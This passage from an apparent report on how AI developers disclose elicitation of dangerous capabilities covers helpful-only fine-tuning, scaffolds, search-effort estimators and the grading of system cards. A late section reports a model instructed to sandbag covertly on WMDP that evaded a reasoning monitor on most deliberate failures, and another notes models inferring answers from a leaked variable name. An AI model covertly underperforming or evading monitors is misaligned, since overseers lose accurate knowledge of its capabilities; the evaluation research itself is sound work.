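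METR (2025), one of OpenAI's outside reviewers, signed a nondisclosure agreement and saw a detailed description of the training data, the training tasks and an early draft of the paper. One of its most urgent recommendations was to train on biology data more like ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in lab protocols. OpenAI's o3 model had beaten expert scores on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA. OpenAI added a set of protocols into which o3 had inserted errors, but the fine-tuned model still scored below the experts.

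This episode supports summary disclosure, provided the summary describes the data by type. METR saw much more than a summary, but an outsider could have noticed the gap from a public list of data types and the name of the test. The number of biology examples would not have revealed it. However, a list of types could not have shown whether the added protocols were good. If o3 had introduced obvious errors, the training would have taught the model little about the subtle errors that experts catch, and the public description would have been the same.

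Wallace and colleagues considered whether their account would help attackers. They concluded that the benefit of openness outweighed the risk because they shared only high-level details and kept the fine-tuned weights private. Even so, an attacker could use their list of gaps to decide what to try next. That risk seems acceptable, since someone capable of this training would probably think of collecting real-world vulnerabilities anyway.

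### When a helpful-only model scores lower

Removing a model's refusals should raise its score on questions it would otherwise refuse. On one biology test, the ordinary version of gpt-oss refused every question and scored zero, while the fully fine-tuned version beat the human experts. Yet helpful-only models sometimes score lower than the released model, as in the OpenAI model card that McCaslin and colleagues cite.

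One reason is that training changes weights the model also uses for everything else. If the training rewards compliance but doesn't check whether answers are right, the model can also learn to give confident but bad answers. Wallace and colleagues brought refusals close to zero while preserving scores on a general science test, but they had to adjust the training settings to do it, a step that a team in a hurry might skip.

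Developers sometimes create the helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot of the model, so it misses the last rounds of training, which can also affect results. Removing refusals helps little in tests that provoke few of them. In the hacking comparison, Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary version of o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

A low score from a helpful-only model could therefore mean that the original model lacks the ability or that the modification damaged that ability. Developers can help readers tell which by reporting both versions' scores on a harmless test of similar difficulty. If the helpful-only version scores much lower than the original on that test, its dangerous-capability score is probably too low. If developers ran both versions on the dangerous-capability test, the higher score is the better estimate of what an attacker could get from the model.

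METR asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after the malicious fine-tuning, and to explain which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability. OpenAI responded by publishing several results for a version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed. Readers can compare these results with those of the version trained further in biology or hacking to see how much the extra training added.

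### What better descriptions recover

Developers could easily supply some of the missing information. Readers could tell Astra's two harnesses apart if developers had to state what information a model retains between steps. If developers also had to name the fine-tuning method and the type of data, they could no longer just write "custom fine-tuning".

Ablation tables help show differences that categories miss, but their results depend on the rest of the setup. Changing Astra's reasoning effort moved the score by as much as 45 points with the Standard harness, but by about three with the Provider Adapter harness. A developer who used only the Standard harness could have published an accurate table of all six effort levels, with the score still rising at the highest, and concluded that reasoning effort mattered most. The table would not have shown the effect of memory.

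Naming an open-source scaffold is better still, because outsiders can read the code. McCaslin and colleagues accept the name of a public framework, such as the ReAct agent in the AI Security Institute's Inspect software, as a sufficient description of the scaffold. The developer should add the version and settings, since one framework can support many configurations. ARC Prize publishes its configuration files and, for ARC-AGI-3, replays of the games. OpenAI's staff could identify the faults in the official harness because they could see how it worked and what the model had done.

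An open scaffold can still be weak, as the Standard harness was for OpenAI's models. The people who spotted the problem worked for the company that trained the model and knew that the model was meant to keep its earlier reasoning. An independent reader might have studied the same code and seen nothing wrong.

A developer with a private scaffold could run it on a harmless public test and publish the score beside the best result from an open scaffold with the same model. A much lower score would be a clear warning that the private scaffold is weak, but a good score would be less conclusive, because a scaffold that works well on puzzle games may lack the tools for attacking a network.

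Scaffold categories and fine-tuning scale don't show the quality of the prompts or training data. Two prompts can both ask for step-by-step reasoning when only one names the notation that the checking program needs. A dataset of expert-written protocols may also be full of mistakes. Developers can help readers judge a prompt by publishing its harmless parts, but someone has to read the examples in hazardous training data to judge their quality.

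Categories also tend to improve only after someone finds a problem. Before OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, few people designing a disclosure form would have thought to ask whether the scaffold kept the model's private reasoning, a setting that made a 36-point difference. They can ask about it now, but they may not know to ask about other settings with effects as large.

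## Judging the search behind the reported setup

Testers search for a setup by trying prompts, tools and settings and keeping whatever scores best. Most of the figures in a model report describe the setup they kept. On the diligent chorale developer's form, the ten attempts per melody and the limit of 50,000 tokens belong to the best of fourteen prompts, and the other thirteen appear only as a count. If the search was brief or covered the wrong options, the scores can fall far below what the model could do, even when the scored runs are numerous and expensive.

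### A precedent from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers ran into this problem years ago with hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training a model. A team would train many versions, keep the best and publish its score. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) checked fifty papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the winning settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range of settings searched.

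The missing numbers could change a paper's conclusion. In one comparison, a simple statistical classifier did better on average than a neural network when each got fewer than ten trials, and worse when each got more. In another, the researchers needed about 55 trials and 18 days of processor time before they could expect to match the published accuracy of a reading-comprehension model, because the original paper hadn't reported how it searched.

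Dodge and colleagues proposed that researchers publish the expected best result as a function of the number of settings tried. The value for two settings, for example, is how well the better of two settings picked at random would do on average. Researchers can calculate this curve from the trials they have already run.

### Five configurations

Suppose a tester tries five configurations on 100 practice melodies and gets scores of 20, 22, 25, 30 and 48. As before, a score under 40 would mean the model lacks the skill.

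Let B be the number of configurations tried, and sort their scores from lowest to highest. The original estimator of the expected best of n is

expected best of n = Σ x(i) × [ (i/B)^n − ((i−1)/B)^n ]

where x(i) is the i-th lowest score and the sum runs over all B scores. The part in square brackets is the chance that x(i) is the highest of n random draws. For two draws from five, the chances are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, which gives 34.1.

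This formula allows the same configuration to be drawn twice. An alternative, now known as the unbiased estimator, prevents this by replacing (i/B)^n with C(i, n)/C(B, n), and likewise for i−1. There are ten ways to pick two different configurations from the five. The better score is 48 in four of them, 30 in three, 25 in two and 22 in one, so the average better score is 35.4.

| Configurations tried | Original estimator | Unbiased estimator |
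|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| 2 | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 4 | 39.9 | 44.4 |
| 5 | 41.7 | 48.0 |

The gap is widest at five. Five draws that allow repeats miss the 48 about a third of the time, while five different configurations always include it. (If every score is simply a pass or a fail, the unbiased formula turns into the formula for pass@k.)

A short search can easily mislead. In six of the example's ten possible pairs of configurations, the tester never tries the one that scored 48, reports 30 at most and concludes that the model lacks the skill.

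Some of the gain from searching is luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true success rate. If all five configurations had the same true success rate of 29%, the best of them would still average about 34 on 100 melodies. Luck could explain a score of 34, though 48 is far too high, so the tester should score the winning configuration again on melodies not used to choose it.

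### The dispute over the estimators

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the original estimator is too low on average for any n above one, unless the scores never vary, and derived the unbiased alternative. In their simulations based on two real document classifiers, with 25 trials each, the original estimator's average estimates put the wrong classifier ahead for n between 20 and 25.

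They also criticized the margin of error, which researchers often calculate with the bootstrap, a method that resamples the existing trials thousands of times. With 50 trials, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it only about 70% of the time by n = 20. Resampling can never produce a score higher than the best one already found, so the interval gives little information about a better configuration that nobody sampled.

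In their 2021 reply, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues accepted that their original estimator was biased but argued that an unbiased estimator can be right on average and still be far off in most individual cases. In their simulations with 30 trials, the unbiased estimator varied the most from sample to sample, and the original had the lowest mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth. They then took 100 real trials of each of two text classifiers and drew samples of 15 to 30 trials from them. The worse classifier came out ahead more often with the unbiased estimator than with the original, so they kept recommending the original.

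That is a good argument when the goal is to compare two methods. It's weaker for dangerous-capability tests, because mean squared error penalises an estimate five points too low the same as one five points too high. A developer deciding whether to release a model should care more about the low estimate, which is a reason to prefer the unbiased estimator.

But a developer can publish the sorted list of scores, here five numbers, without any prompts or code, and let readers calculate whichever curve they prefer.

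### When a low score is the aim

A researcher promoting a new method benefits from searching harder for good settings for that method than for its competitors. Dodge and colleagues reran four methods from a paper on scientific reasoning to see how many trials each needed, on average, to match its published accuracy. The paper's new method needed about 20, and the simplest competitor needed two. Given many trials, all four did substantially better than the paper had reported.

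A developer hoping to show that its model is safe has the opposite incentive. Like a researcher tuning a rival's method, it gains by stopping early. This needn't involve dishonesty. A team that gets a reassuring score of 30 has little reason to try another configuration, whereas a team that wanted a high score would keep going.

Readers of a model report should check whether the search was too short, whereas in a paper about a new method the worry is that a long search produced the top score. Dodge and colleagues' rule for comparing methods with unequal search budgets is also useful here. If the method with the smaller budget wins, a bigger budget wouldn't have changed the result, but if it loses, the cause could be the method or the budget. Likewise, a short search can be enough to show that a model crosses a danger threshold, but not that it stays below one.

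Developers could also make a short search look long. Suppose the tester adds ten careless configurations that each score 20. The count rises from five to fifteen and the best score stays at 48, but the expected best of two falls from 35.4 to 25.8 by the unbiased formula. The skill now looks much harder to elicit, although the model hasn't changed. An attacker who knows what works wouldn't choose at random from a pool full of bad configurations, so readers should give the best score far more weight than the left-hand side of the curve.

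### What the curve leaves out

Whatever the scores, the expected best always rises by less with each added configuration, so some flattening follows from the arithmetic alone. The original estimator exaggerates this flattening. In the table above, going from four configurations to five adds 1.8 points by that estimator and 3.6 by the unbiased one. Dodge and colleagues warn that their curve will appear to level off towards the best score observed, and they make no claim about results beyond the number of settings tried.

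If testers drew configurations at random from a fixed pool, readers could calculate the chance that the next draw would beat all B earlier ones. Ignoring ties, it is 1/(B+1), or one in six after five tries and one in fifteen after fourteen.

Both estimators assume independent random draws, but testers seldom work that way. They read the failures, change something and try again. Dodge and colleagues describe manual search as the least reproducible kind, since different people make different decisions. The order of the scores matters in a manual search, and sorting the scores discards it. If the tester's five scores came in the order 20, 22, 25, 30, 48, the last change added 18 points and the tester stopped while the scores were still rising. If they came in the order 48, 20, 30, 22, 25, none of the four later attempts beat the first. The expected-best curve is the same in both cases. Developers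 who search by hand should publish the scores in order, ideally with the staff hours spent between attempts.

Even an ordered list covers only the ideas someone thought of. The diligent developer's fourteen prompts, none of which named the right notation, would give a nearly flat curve at about 14 points. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own experiments, where a different search range could have moved the curves up or down.

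Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, says that better prompting techniques kept raising scores, so it was hard to tell whether a negative result meant something or whether a better technique would overturn it. Its example is Google's Gemini Ultra, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on a test of general knowledge by using a new way of combining reasoned answers. With a plain majority vote over 32 answers, GPT-4 was still ahead.

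*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that there is no clear limit to how much elicitation testers should do, because further improvement is always possible. It considers asking for more "quality-weighted" effort than an attacker would put in, but says this is probably too conservative and leaves the question open. The weighting is difficult. Fourteen prompts are easy to count, but a measure of their quality would have to come from somewhere else, and the failures are the most promising source.

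### METR's guidelines

METR's guidelines for capability elicitation help testers decide when they have done enough. Testers begin with basic elicitation on a development set, then sort the remaining failures by whether modest extra work would fix them. METR calls the fixable ones spurious failures.

In the chorale test, a sound harmonisation in the wrong notation is a spurious failure, and so is an answer cut off in the last bar because the model ran out of tokens. But if the model keeps writing forbidden parallel fifths after the tester has explained the rule, marked each error and allowed several more drafts, the failure probably reflects a real limit on what the model can do.

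Sorting failures by whether they look fixable helps testers judge whether the score understates what the model can do. When METR tested OpenAI's o1, a small amount of work on the scaffold raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR said it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities in the time it had. A tester who looked only at the score could have reported it as a measure of what o1 could do.

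Fixable failures aren't rare. The AI Security Institute's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) reviews 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking exercises. One model didn't engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It used the tool meant for submitting each exercise's hidden text to submit apologies and refusals, calling it some 60,000 times over 710 attempts. Three other models tried for a while, then gave up and told the user what to do next or asked for more information. The institute also found that one company's reasoning models hardly reasoned, even though it had set them to a high level of reasoning.

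AISI says it would have missed these problems if it had taken the success rates at face value. It didn't rerun the attempts with the faults fixed, so it doesn't know how many more exercises the models would have solved. Its review found signs of problems, and METR's second step goes further by checking whether such problems can be fixed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the published style of testing under-elicited performance by nearly 50% on an airline customer-service exercise. They examined records from the exercise and counted a task as passed only if the model succeeded in all five attempts. Customer service is very different from hacking, but the finding suggests that the problem isn't confined to refusals of dangerous requests.

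### The UK protocol

The AI Security Institute's July 2025 protocol is a checklist for its own researchers that covers the search. They begin by choosing a baseline to measure gains against, deciding what kind of analysis to do and running a pilot study. They also guard against leakage between the tasks used for tuning and those used for scoring. They then move on to what the institute calls craftsmanship, which means finding and fixing egregious failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly and trying every prompting technique that might help.

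Researchers following the protocol record both negative and positive results in a shared format so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. The resulting record is almost exactly the list of discarded configurations that an outside reader would want. The institute keeps it for internal use, but any organisation that works this way could publish the scores with very little effort.

"Exhausting" prompting techniques is a demanding standard, and the protocol can't specify when a tester has met it. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms and has set up a working group on them. A developer's statement that it followed the checklist would therefore be decent evidence that its search was orderly, but weaker evidence that it was inventive.

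The International Network, which cites the UK protocol, recommends dividing the tasks into three sets. It adds an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, used for trying things out by hand, before the tuning and final sets described earlier. It tells evaluators not to look at the final set while they are tuning.

This slightly complicates METR's second step, because testers have to read failures on the final set to sort them. They can do so safely once they have recorded the final score. If they then repair a fault, they should measure the gain on fresh tasks. Reusing the same tasks would tend to inflate the new score, which is a serious flaw when the score is used to advertise a model but a much smaller one when it is used to argue that the model is harmless.

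### Counting fixable failures

A developer could summarize the sorting by publishing how many failures looked fixable with modest extra work, how many didn't, and how many the reader of the transcripts couldn't classify. The one-page form already covers why attempts failed, but a reason such as "broke the rules of the style" doesn't show whether a better prompt would have prevented the failure.

In this invented example, two developers, Alder and Birch, each test a model on 100 melodies. Each model solves 35, five short of the threshold, and each developer reads at least one failed attempt at every unsolved melody.

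| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 35 | 35 |
| Failed, fixable | 2 | 24 |
| Failed, undecided | 2 | 5 |
| Failed, not fixable | 61 | 36 |
| Score if every fixable and undecided failure became a success | 39 | 64 |

The last row is a worst case. Repairing one fault often uncovers another, so Birch's model would probably score less than 64 after the repairs. But Birch can't claim that its model lacks the skill until it makes the repairs and reruns the test. Alder's claim is much stronger, although the two models have the same score, because Alder's model would stay below 40 even if every doubtful failure became a success.

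Because the margin is this thin, Alder has to read a failure for each of the 65 melodies. If it had read failures for only 40 melodies chosen at random and found two that were fixable and none undecided, as many as seven of the 65 could still be fixable at 95% confidence, enough to bring the score to 42.

The sample also has to be random. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide by staff of the British and American government institutes, METR and others. It suggests many ways of choosing transcripts, such as taking attempts that hit the token limit or that failed on easy tasks. These methods are good for finding faults but not for calculating a percentage, because they select the transcripts where faults are most likely.

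"Modest" needs a number as well. A developer could define it as, say, two days' work by one engineer, with no new training data, and fix that definition before anyone reads a transcript. The right amount depends on the attacker. Two days is generous for an amateur, but a funded team might work on a single target for months. Against such a team, even Alder's 39 shows only that the easy repairs wouldn't be enough.

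An attacker could learn little from these counts. Birch's 24 shows that its model can do better, but not how to achieve that. The list of repairs is much more sensitive and can stay private.

### Who should sort the failures

The developer's own testers know the setup best, but they are poor judges of whether a failure could have been fixed. Every failure they call unfixable supports the claim that the model is safe, and they have already failed to think of the repair. The final decision should be made by people who have no stake in the result and can read the full transcripts. Between them, they need knowledge of the subject and experience of eliciting models. For example, a musician would spot a good harmonisation in an odd notation, and an engineer would notice that the scaffold had cut off the model's reply.

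Two people should sort the same failures separately, and the report should give their rate of agreement. Where they disagree, the failure should count as undecided, which puts it in the worst-case score.

Software can do some of the reading, but it needs supervision. AISI used a language model to check messages for signs such as refusals, at a cost of about £30 per sign for 90 long transcripts. Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts of hacking exercises for phrases that suggest a refusal, and found that models' wording varied too much for keywords to measure refusals reliably. They also recommend dealing with faults in the test environment, such as missing tools or unclear instructions, before drawing conclusions about the model. Failures caused by those faults count as fixable, because an attacker's tools will presumably work.

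Judges are partly guessing when they decide whether a repair would work, but they can test their guesses. They could pick 20 of Alder's "not fixable" melodies at random and give an engineer the agreed two days to improve the setup. If the engineer fixes none of the 20, the label deserves some trust. If the engineer fixes five, about a quarter of the 61 melodies with that label may be fixable, and Alder's worst case rises from 39 to about 54. Reporting the result would take one line.

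The counts can also help in a case the one-page form couldn't handle, where the developer never thought to ask the model to plan its chords. An experienced judge might read the failed answers, suspect that planning would help and mark them fixable, so the summary would reflect a technique the developer never tried. But if the judges don't think of planning either, they will agree completely with each other and still put the failures in the wrong row.

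## Grading published model reports

Sorting failures requires the transcripts, but outsiders usually have only the published report. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM to assess how much they disclosed. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship model, or too little to score.

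Two analysts separately scored most of the tests and wrote down their reasons, but only one made the first pass on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for lack of time. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They sent the scores to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the scores. All three had helped to write STREAM. It appeared after the reports, so the companies could not have been following it.

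### What the three reports left out

Taking the best reporting on each point from any of the three, Reed and colleagues found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly satisfied, eight of them fully. Elsewhere they give STREAM 28 criteria. Both numbers fit their checklist, which has 28 lines, some of them alternatives. Three lines apply only if people grade the answers and three only if software does. Another three apply only if the test has a human baseline and two only if it has none. A single test can therefore face at most 23. (The criterion on example questions also appears under three different numbers in the paper. In the checklist it is 1(iii).)

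The figure of 16 makes every company's reporting look better than it was, because no single report came close to it. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one biology test and 8 of 22 on another. The best result for the Claude Opus 4 report was 11 of 23, and the best for the Gemini 2.5 Pro report was 5 of 19.

No report earned full credit for describing its elicitation. None included an example question or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have wanted to protect sensitive or commercially valuable details, or may not have thought to include them. Secrecy is a poor reason for not stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion, because a developer can say which scores would have alarmed it without revealing how it ran the tests.

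Google's report also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was unfair to the experts, however, because they had answered a harder version of the questions than the model had.

### How a tie hid an improvement

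The same difference in format affected the o3 report. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, consists of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. A reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of troubleshooting.

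SecureBio recommends a version in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The final test has 322 questions, so chance would rarely produce a nine-point gap. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format was saturated, meaning that a better model would no longer score higher. That is possible, although 59% would be a strangely low ceiling. OpenAI had also used an early question set that differed slightly from the final one.

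No attempt count or token budget would have exposed this problem. The o3 report disclosed that it used the single-answer format, but only a reader who knew the alternative would have seen why that mattered. SecureBio's recommendation came out after the report, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might affect the comparison, as it did in the same report for another biology test that it had modified.

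OpenAI has since adopted the harder format. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gave the model's score as 55.78%. Someone who compared that with the earlier 59% and missed the change of format would think Astra was worse at virology than o3.

### Eight developers side by side

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation, using the European Union's code of practice for AI as the standard. The code requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least as good as the state of the art and matches the abilities of potential misusers. Three developers had reported something relevant, while the entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba was "Not Mentioned".

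The attempt counts come from different kinds of test, so they are hard to compare directly. The last column below gives the highest success rate per attempt that is consistent, at 95% confidence, with every attempt failing.

| Developer and model | Reported attempts | Highest rate compatible with only failures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5, on long-form virology questions | 45% |
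| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12, on hacking exercises | 22% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50, on hacking exercises | 26% to 6% |

Google's 50 attempts would support a much stronger claim of inability than Anthropic's five. But hackers can recognise success more easily than novices in virology can, so five attempts may be too many for the virology test and 12 too few for the hacking one.

Some of the other details are more revealing than the counts. Anthropic reported that it had revised prompts after analysing failures, which helps readers judge whether it tried the right things. Google reported two ways of dividing time on tests of machine-learning research, 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, so readers could compare many short attempts with fewer long ones. OpenAI said that it used scaffolding, prompting and custom training where relevant, but did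 not say which of these it used on each test.

"Not Mentioned" doesn't mean a company did no elicitation, and the entries go out of date quickly. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) promised to describe methods and results for biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others.

Meta's omission is harder to excuse because results on its own hacking tests had already shown how much elicitation could matter. According to *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, Meta ran its CyberSecEval 2 tests without elicitation, and Google researchers then used basic techniques to raise performance on one class of these tests from 5% to 100%. The post says Meta acknowledged this in the next version but still did no elicitation. A summary of Meta's effort could have made the original 5% informative only by disclosing that Meta had made no effort at elicitation.

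### GPT-6 Astra and the refused questions

OpenAI's general statement on elicitation has hardly changed since GPT-5. For Astra, OpenAI says it tested "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It also calls its results a lower bound that more prompting or training, longer attempts, or other scaffolds might exceed. Readers have to look at individual tests to learn more.

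OpenAI reports refusals well on biology. It uses probes to detect them and publishes a second score that counts each refusal as a success. A reader can use the two scores to calculate a third that excludes the refused questions. The middle column below shows this third score, assuming that the first score counted every refusal as a failure.

| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
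|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Counting refusals differently changes the verdict only on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists seldom write down, where refusals and partial answers account for 16 of the 60 questions. On ProtocolQA, Astra stays below the threshold even if every refusal is counted as correct, so refusals don't explain its low score, though a poor prompt might.

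The text doesn't give the number of runs for the virology test, but a reader can partly work it out. A single run over 322 questions can't produce 55.78%, because 179 correct answers give 55.59% and 180 give 55.90%. OpenAI probably averaged several runs, and five would reproduce both the raw and the adjusted scores exactly.

The missing details matter little for these four tests. OpenAI uses the tests to judge whether a model has reached its High level, meaning that it can help a novice create a known biological threat. Astra passed three of the thresholds after adjustment and OpenAI treats it as High, so more elicitation could only have strengthened that conclusion.

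### Where the missing details matter

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human help. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests, and OpenAI "therefore" concludes that it need not treat the model as Critical in biology.

| Test | Astra | Helpful-only version | GPT-5.6 Sol | Threshold |
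|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral shell packaging | 0.528 | not in the text | 0.529 | 0.600 |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus and its bacterial host's DNA (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | not in the text | 9.40 |

This reasoning is incomplete because OpenAI calls its scores lower bounds. The conclusion needs evidence that more elicitation would not have raised the scores to the thresholds. OpenAI supplies some by testing a helpful-only version, which did better than the released model on two tests and worse on one. On those three tests, the scores are also far enough from the thresholds that small improvements would not matter. OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary. They draw on internal discussions and outside expertise, including a survey of 14 external experts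 for three of the tests.

The model comes closest to the threshold on the packaging test, so that test's elicitation deserves the most scrutiny. The model receives 5,000 variants of a virus's protein shell, each with a measurement of how well it packages the virus's genetic material, and has to rank 1,100 others. A perfect ranking scores 1. The table below shows the one-page form filled in for this test and for SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test in which the model has to work out what a program does without its source code. The table uses the system card's text but not its charts.

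| Field | Viral shell packaging | SRE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Astra; safeguards not stated | Astra; safeguards not stated |
| Refusals | Not stated | Not stated |
| Attempts and selection rule | Not stated | 1 and 4 attempts; any success counts |
| Limits per attempt | Not stated | Not stated, but Astra used about a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's output tokens |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Not stated | Not stated |
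| Tools and scaffold | Python, web search and a container without graphics chips; scaffold not described | Access to the programs and related files; scaffold not described |
| Prompts | Input data described; wording and versions tried not stated | Six objectives per program; wording and versions tried not stated |
| Fine-tuning | Not stated | Not stated |
| Staff time | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tuning tasks | Not stated | Not stated |
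| Results by setup | 0.528; no uncertainty or number of runs | 99.2% with four attempts |
| Failures | Not stated | Two of 262 programs unsolved; reasons not stated |

The missing details hardly matter for SRE-Bench. The model solved nearly everything, so a reader can tell that the testers tried the right things and that more effort could add very little. However, OpenAI describes its four-attempt figure as the highest accuracy achieved by "any of the trials", which could mean the best of four complete runs rather than the share of programs solved at least once. That share would normally be higher.

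Readers can't properly answer any of the three questions about the packaging test. The list of tools helps a little in judging whether OpenAI tried the right things, since a model could use Python to train a predictor on the 5,000 examples. But the text doesn't show how long the model had, how many approaches it tried or whether its score was still rising. The text would probably not earn even STREAM's half point for elicitation, which requires describing the prompting and sampling as well as the tools.

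The near tie with GPT-5.6 Sol makes these gaps more troubling. Perhaps neither model can do better, or perhaps both trained much the same predictor and stopped, in which case the score would reflect the setup more than their understanding of biology. The tie between o1 and o3 also looked like a lack of progress. A few results at larger token limits would help settle the question.

### Better reporting on hacking

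Astra's card gives more elicitation details on hacking, where OpenAI concludes that the model does reach the Critical level. For ExploitGym, a set of 869 exercises in turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports how success varies with output tokens, with a token cap but no time limit. For ExploitBench, it explains that the score combines progress across five attempts at each of 41 flaws.

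OpenAI also had Astra search for unknown flaws in a web browser and an operating system, and it reports the scaffold (its standard Codex harness), the reasoning effort (Ultra) and the maximum number of helper agents (64). Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, then another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. The experts supervising Astra were not allowed to offer ideas. A skilled attacker working with the model could, so their attack may well take less time.

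Readers need almost the reverse, because the claim that Astra falls short in biology depends far more on how hard the testers tried. OpenAI regards the potential harm from biology as severe. That can justify withholding a prompt for designing viruses, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of attempts at ranking protein shells.

The outside testing has a similar strength. According to the card, Irregular saw Astra solve nine of the ten long hacking exercises in CyScenarioBench at least once and succeed in 59% of attempts on average. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also separates results on real software and hardware by difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, but none of the seven in the top category. Readers can see that repeated attempts help on some exercises and that Irregular found no success on the most difficult targets.

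High scores can also mislead. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one exercise, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one by its catalogue number and used that instead. It received full credit because the attack worked. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

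### What OpenAI found in the transcripts

OpenAI is retiring a protein-binding test that asked the model to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without telling it that only one would. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Someone who knew there was one binder could reach about 20% by guessing. The test is being retired partly because OpenAI's staff found in transcripts that some interim versions of the model had worked out that there was only one binder from a variable whose name contained "single_true". A summary of attempts and tokens would not have revealed this leak, which OpenAI disclosed in a sentence about the transcripts.

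Transcripts have limits too. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately failed, compared with nearly all of those GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately failed. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is evidence that it can sandbag covertly, but not that it is inclined to. Still, failures labelled "wrong answer" are weaker evidence in Astra's case than they would be for a model that couldn't hide its reasons.

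### Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini

Anthropic's conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 depend heavily on comparisons with earlier models. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says the model can help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but does not reach the level for novel ones (CB-2). Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had judged enough to keep that model below CB-2.

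This argument depends on how well both models were tested. If the same prompt or scaffold held both back, they would look alike and share their weaknesses. The key question is whether those weaknesses are fixable failures in METR's sense, and the summary doesn't cover it.

The summary's paragraph on biology touches on two of the form's twelve fields, results and failures, but gives no numbers for either. On hacking, the summary says that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every test in the card and showed "no indication" of being able to develop novel offensive capabilities. Readers have to look in the card's test sections for attempts, token limits and scaffolds. From the summary alone, they can't tell how much the testers tried or whether trying more would have helped. The shared weaknesses hint at whether the testers tried the right things only if the card's later sections explain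 what Anthropic did to overcome them.

The summary does mention elicitation in a test of running a covert influence campaign. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5, which was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Readers can infer from "helpful-only" that refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison has enough detail to fill in part of the form for Google's hacking tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reports that Google gave the model 10 to 50 attempts, tools, and a scaffold that let it reason step by step and reflect on its work. This gives readers a fair idea of how much effort Google made and some idea of its methods, but a range of attempt counts can't show whether more attempts would have helped.

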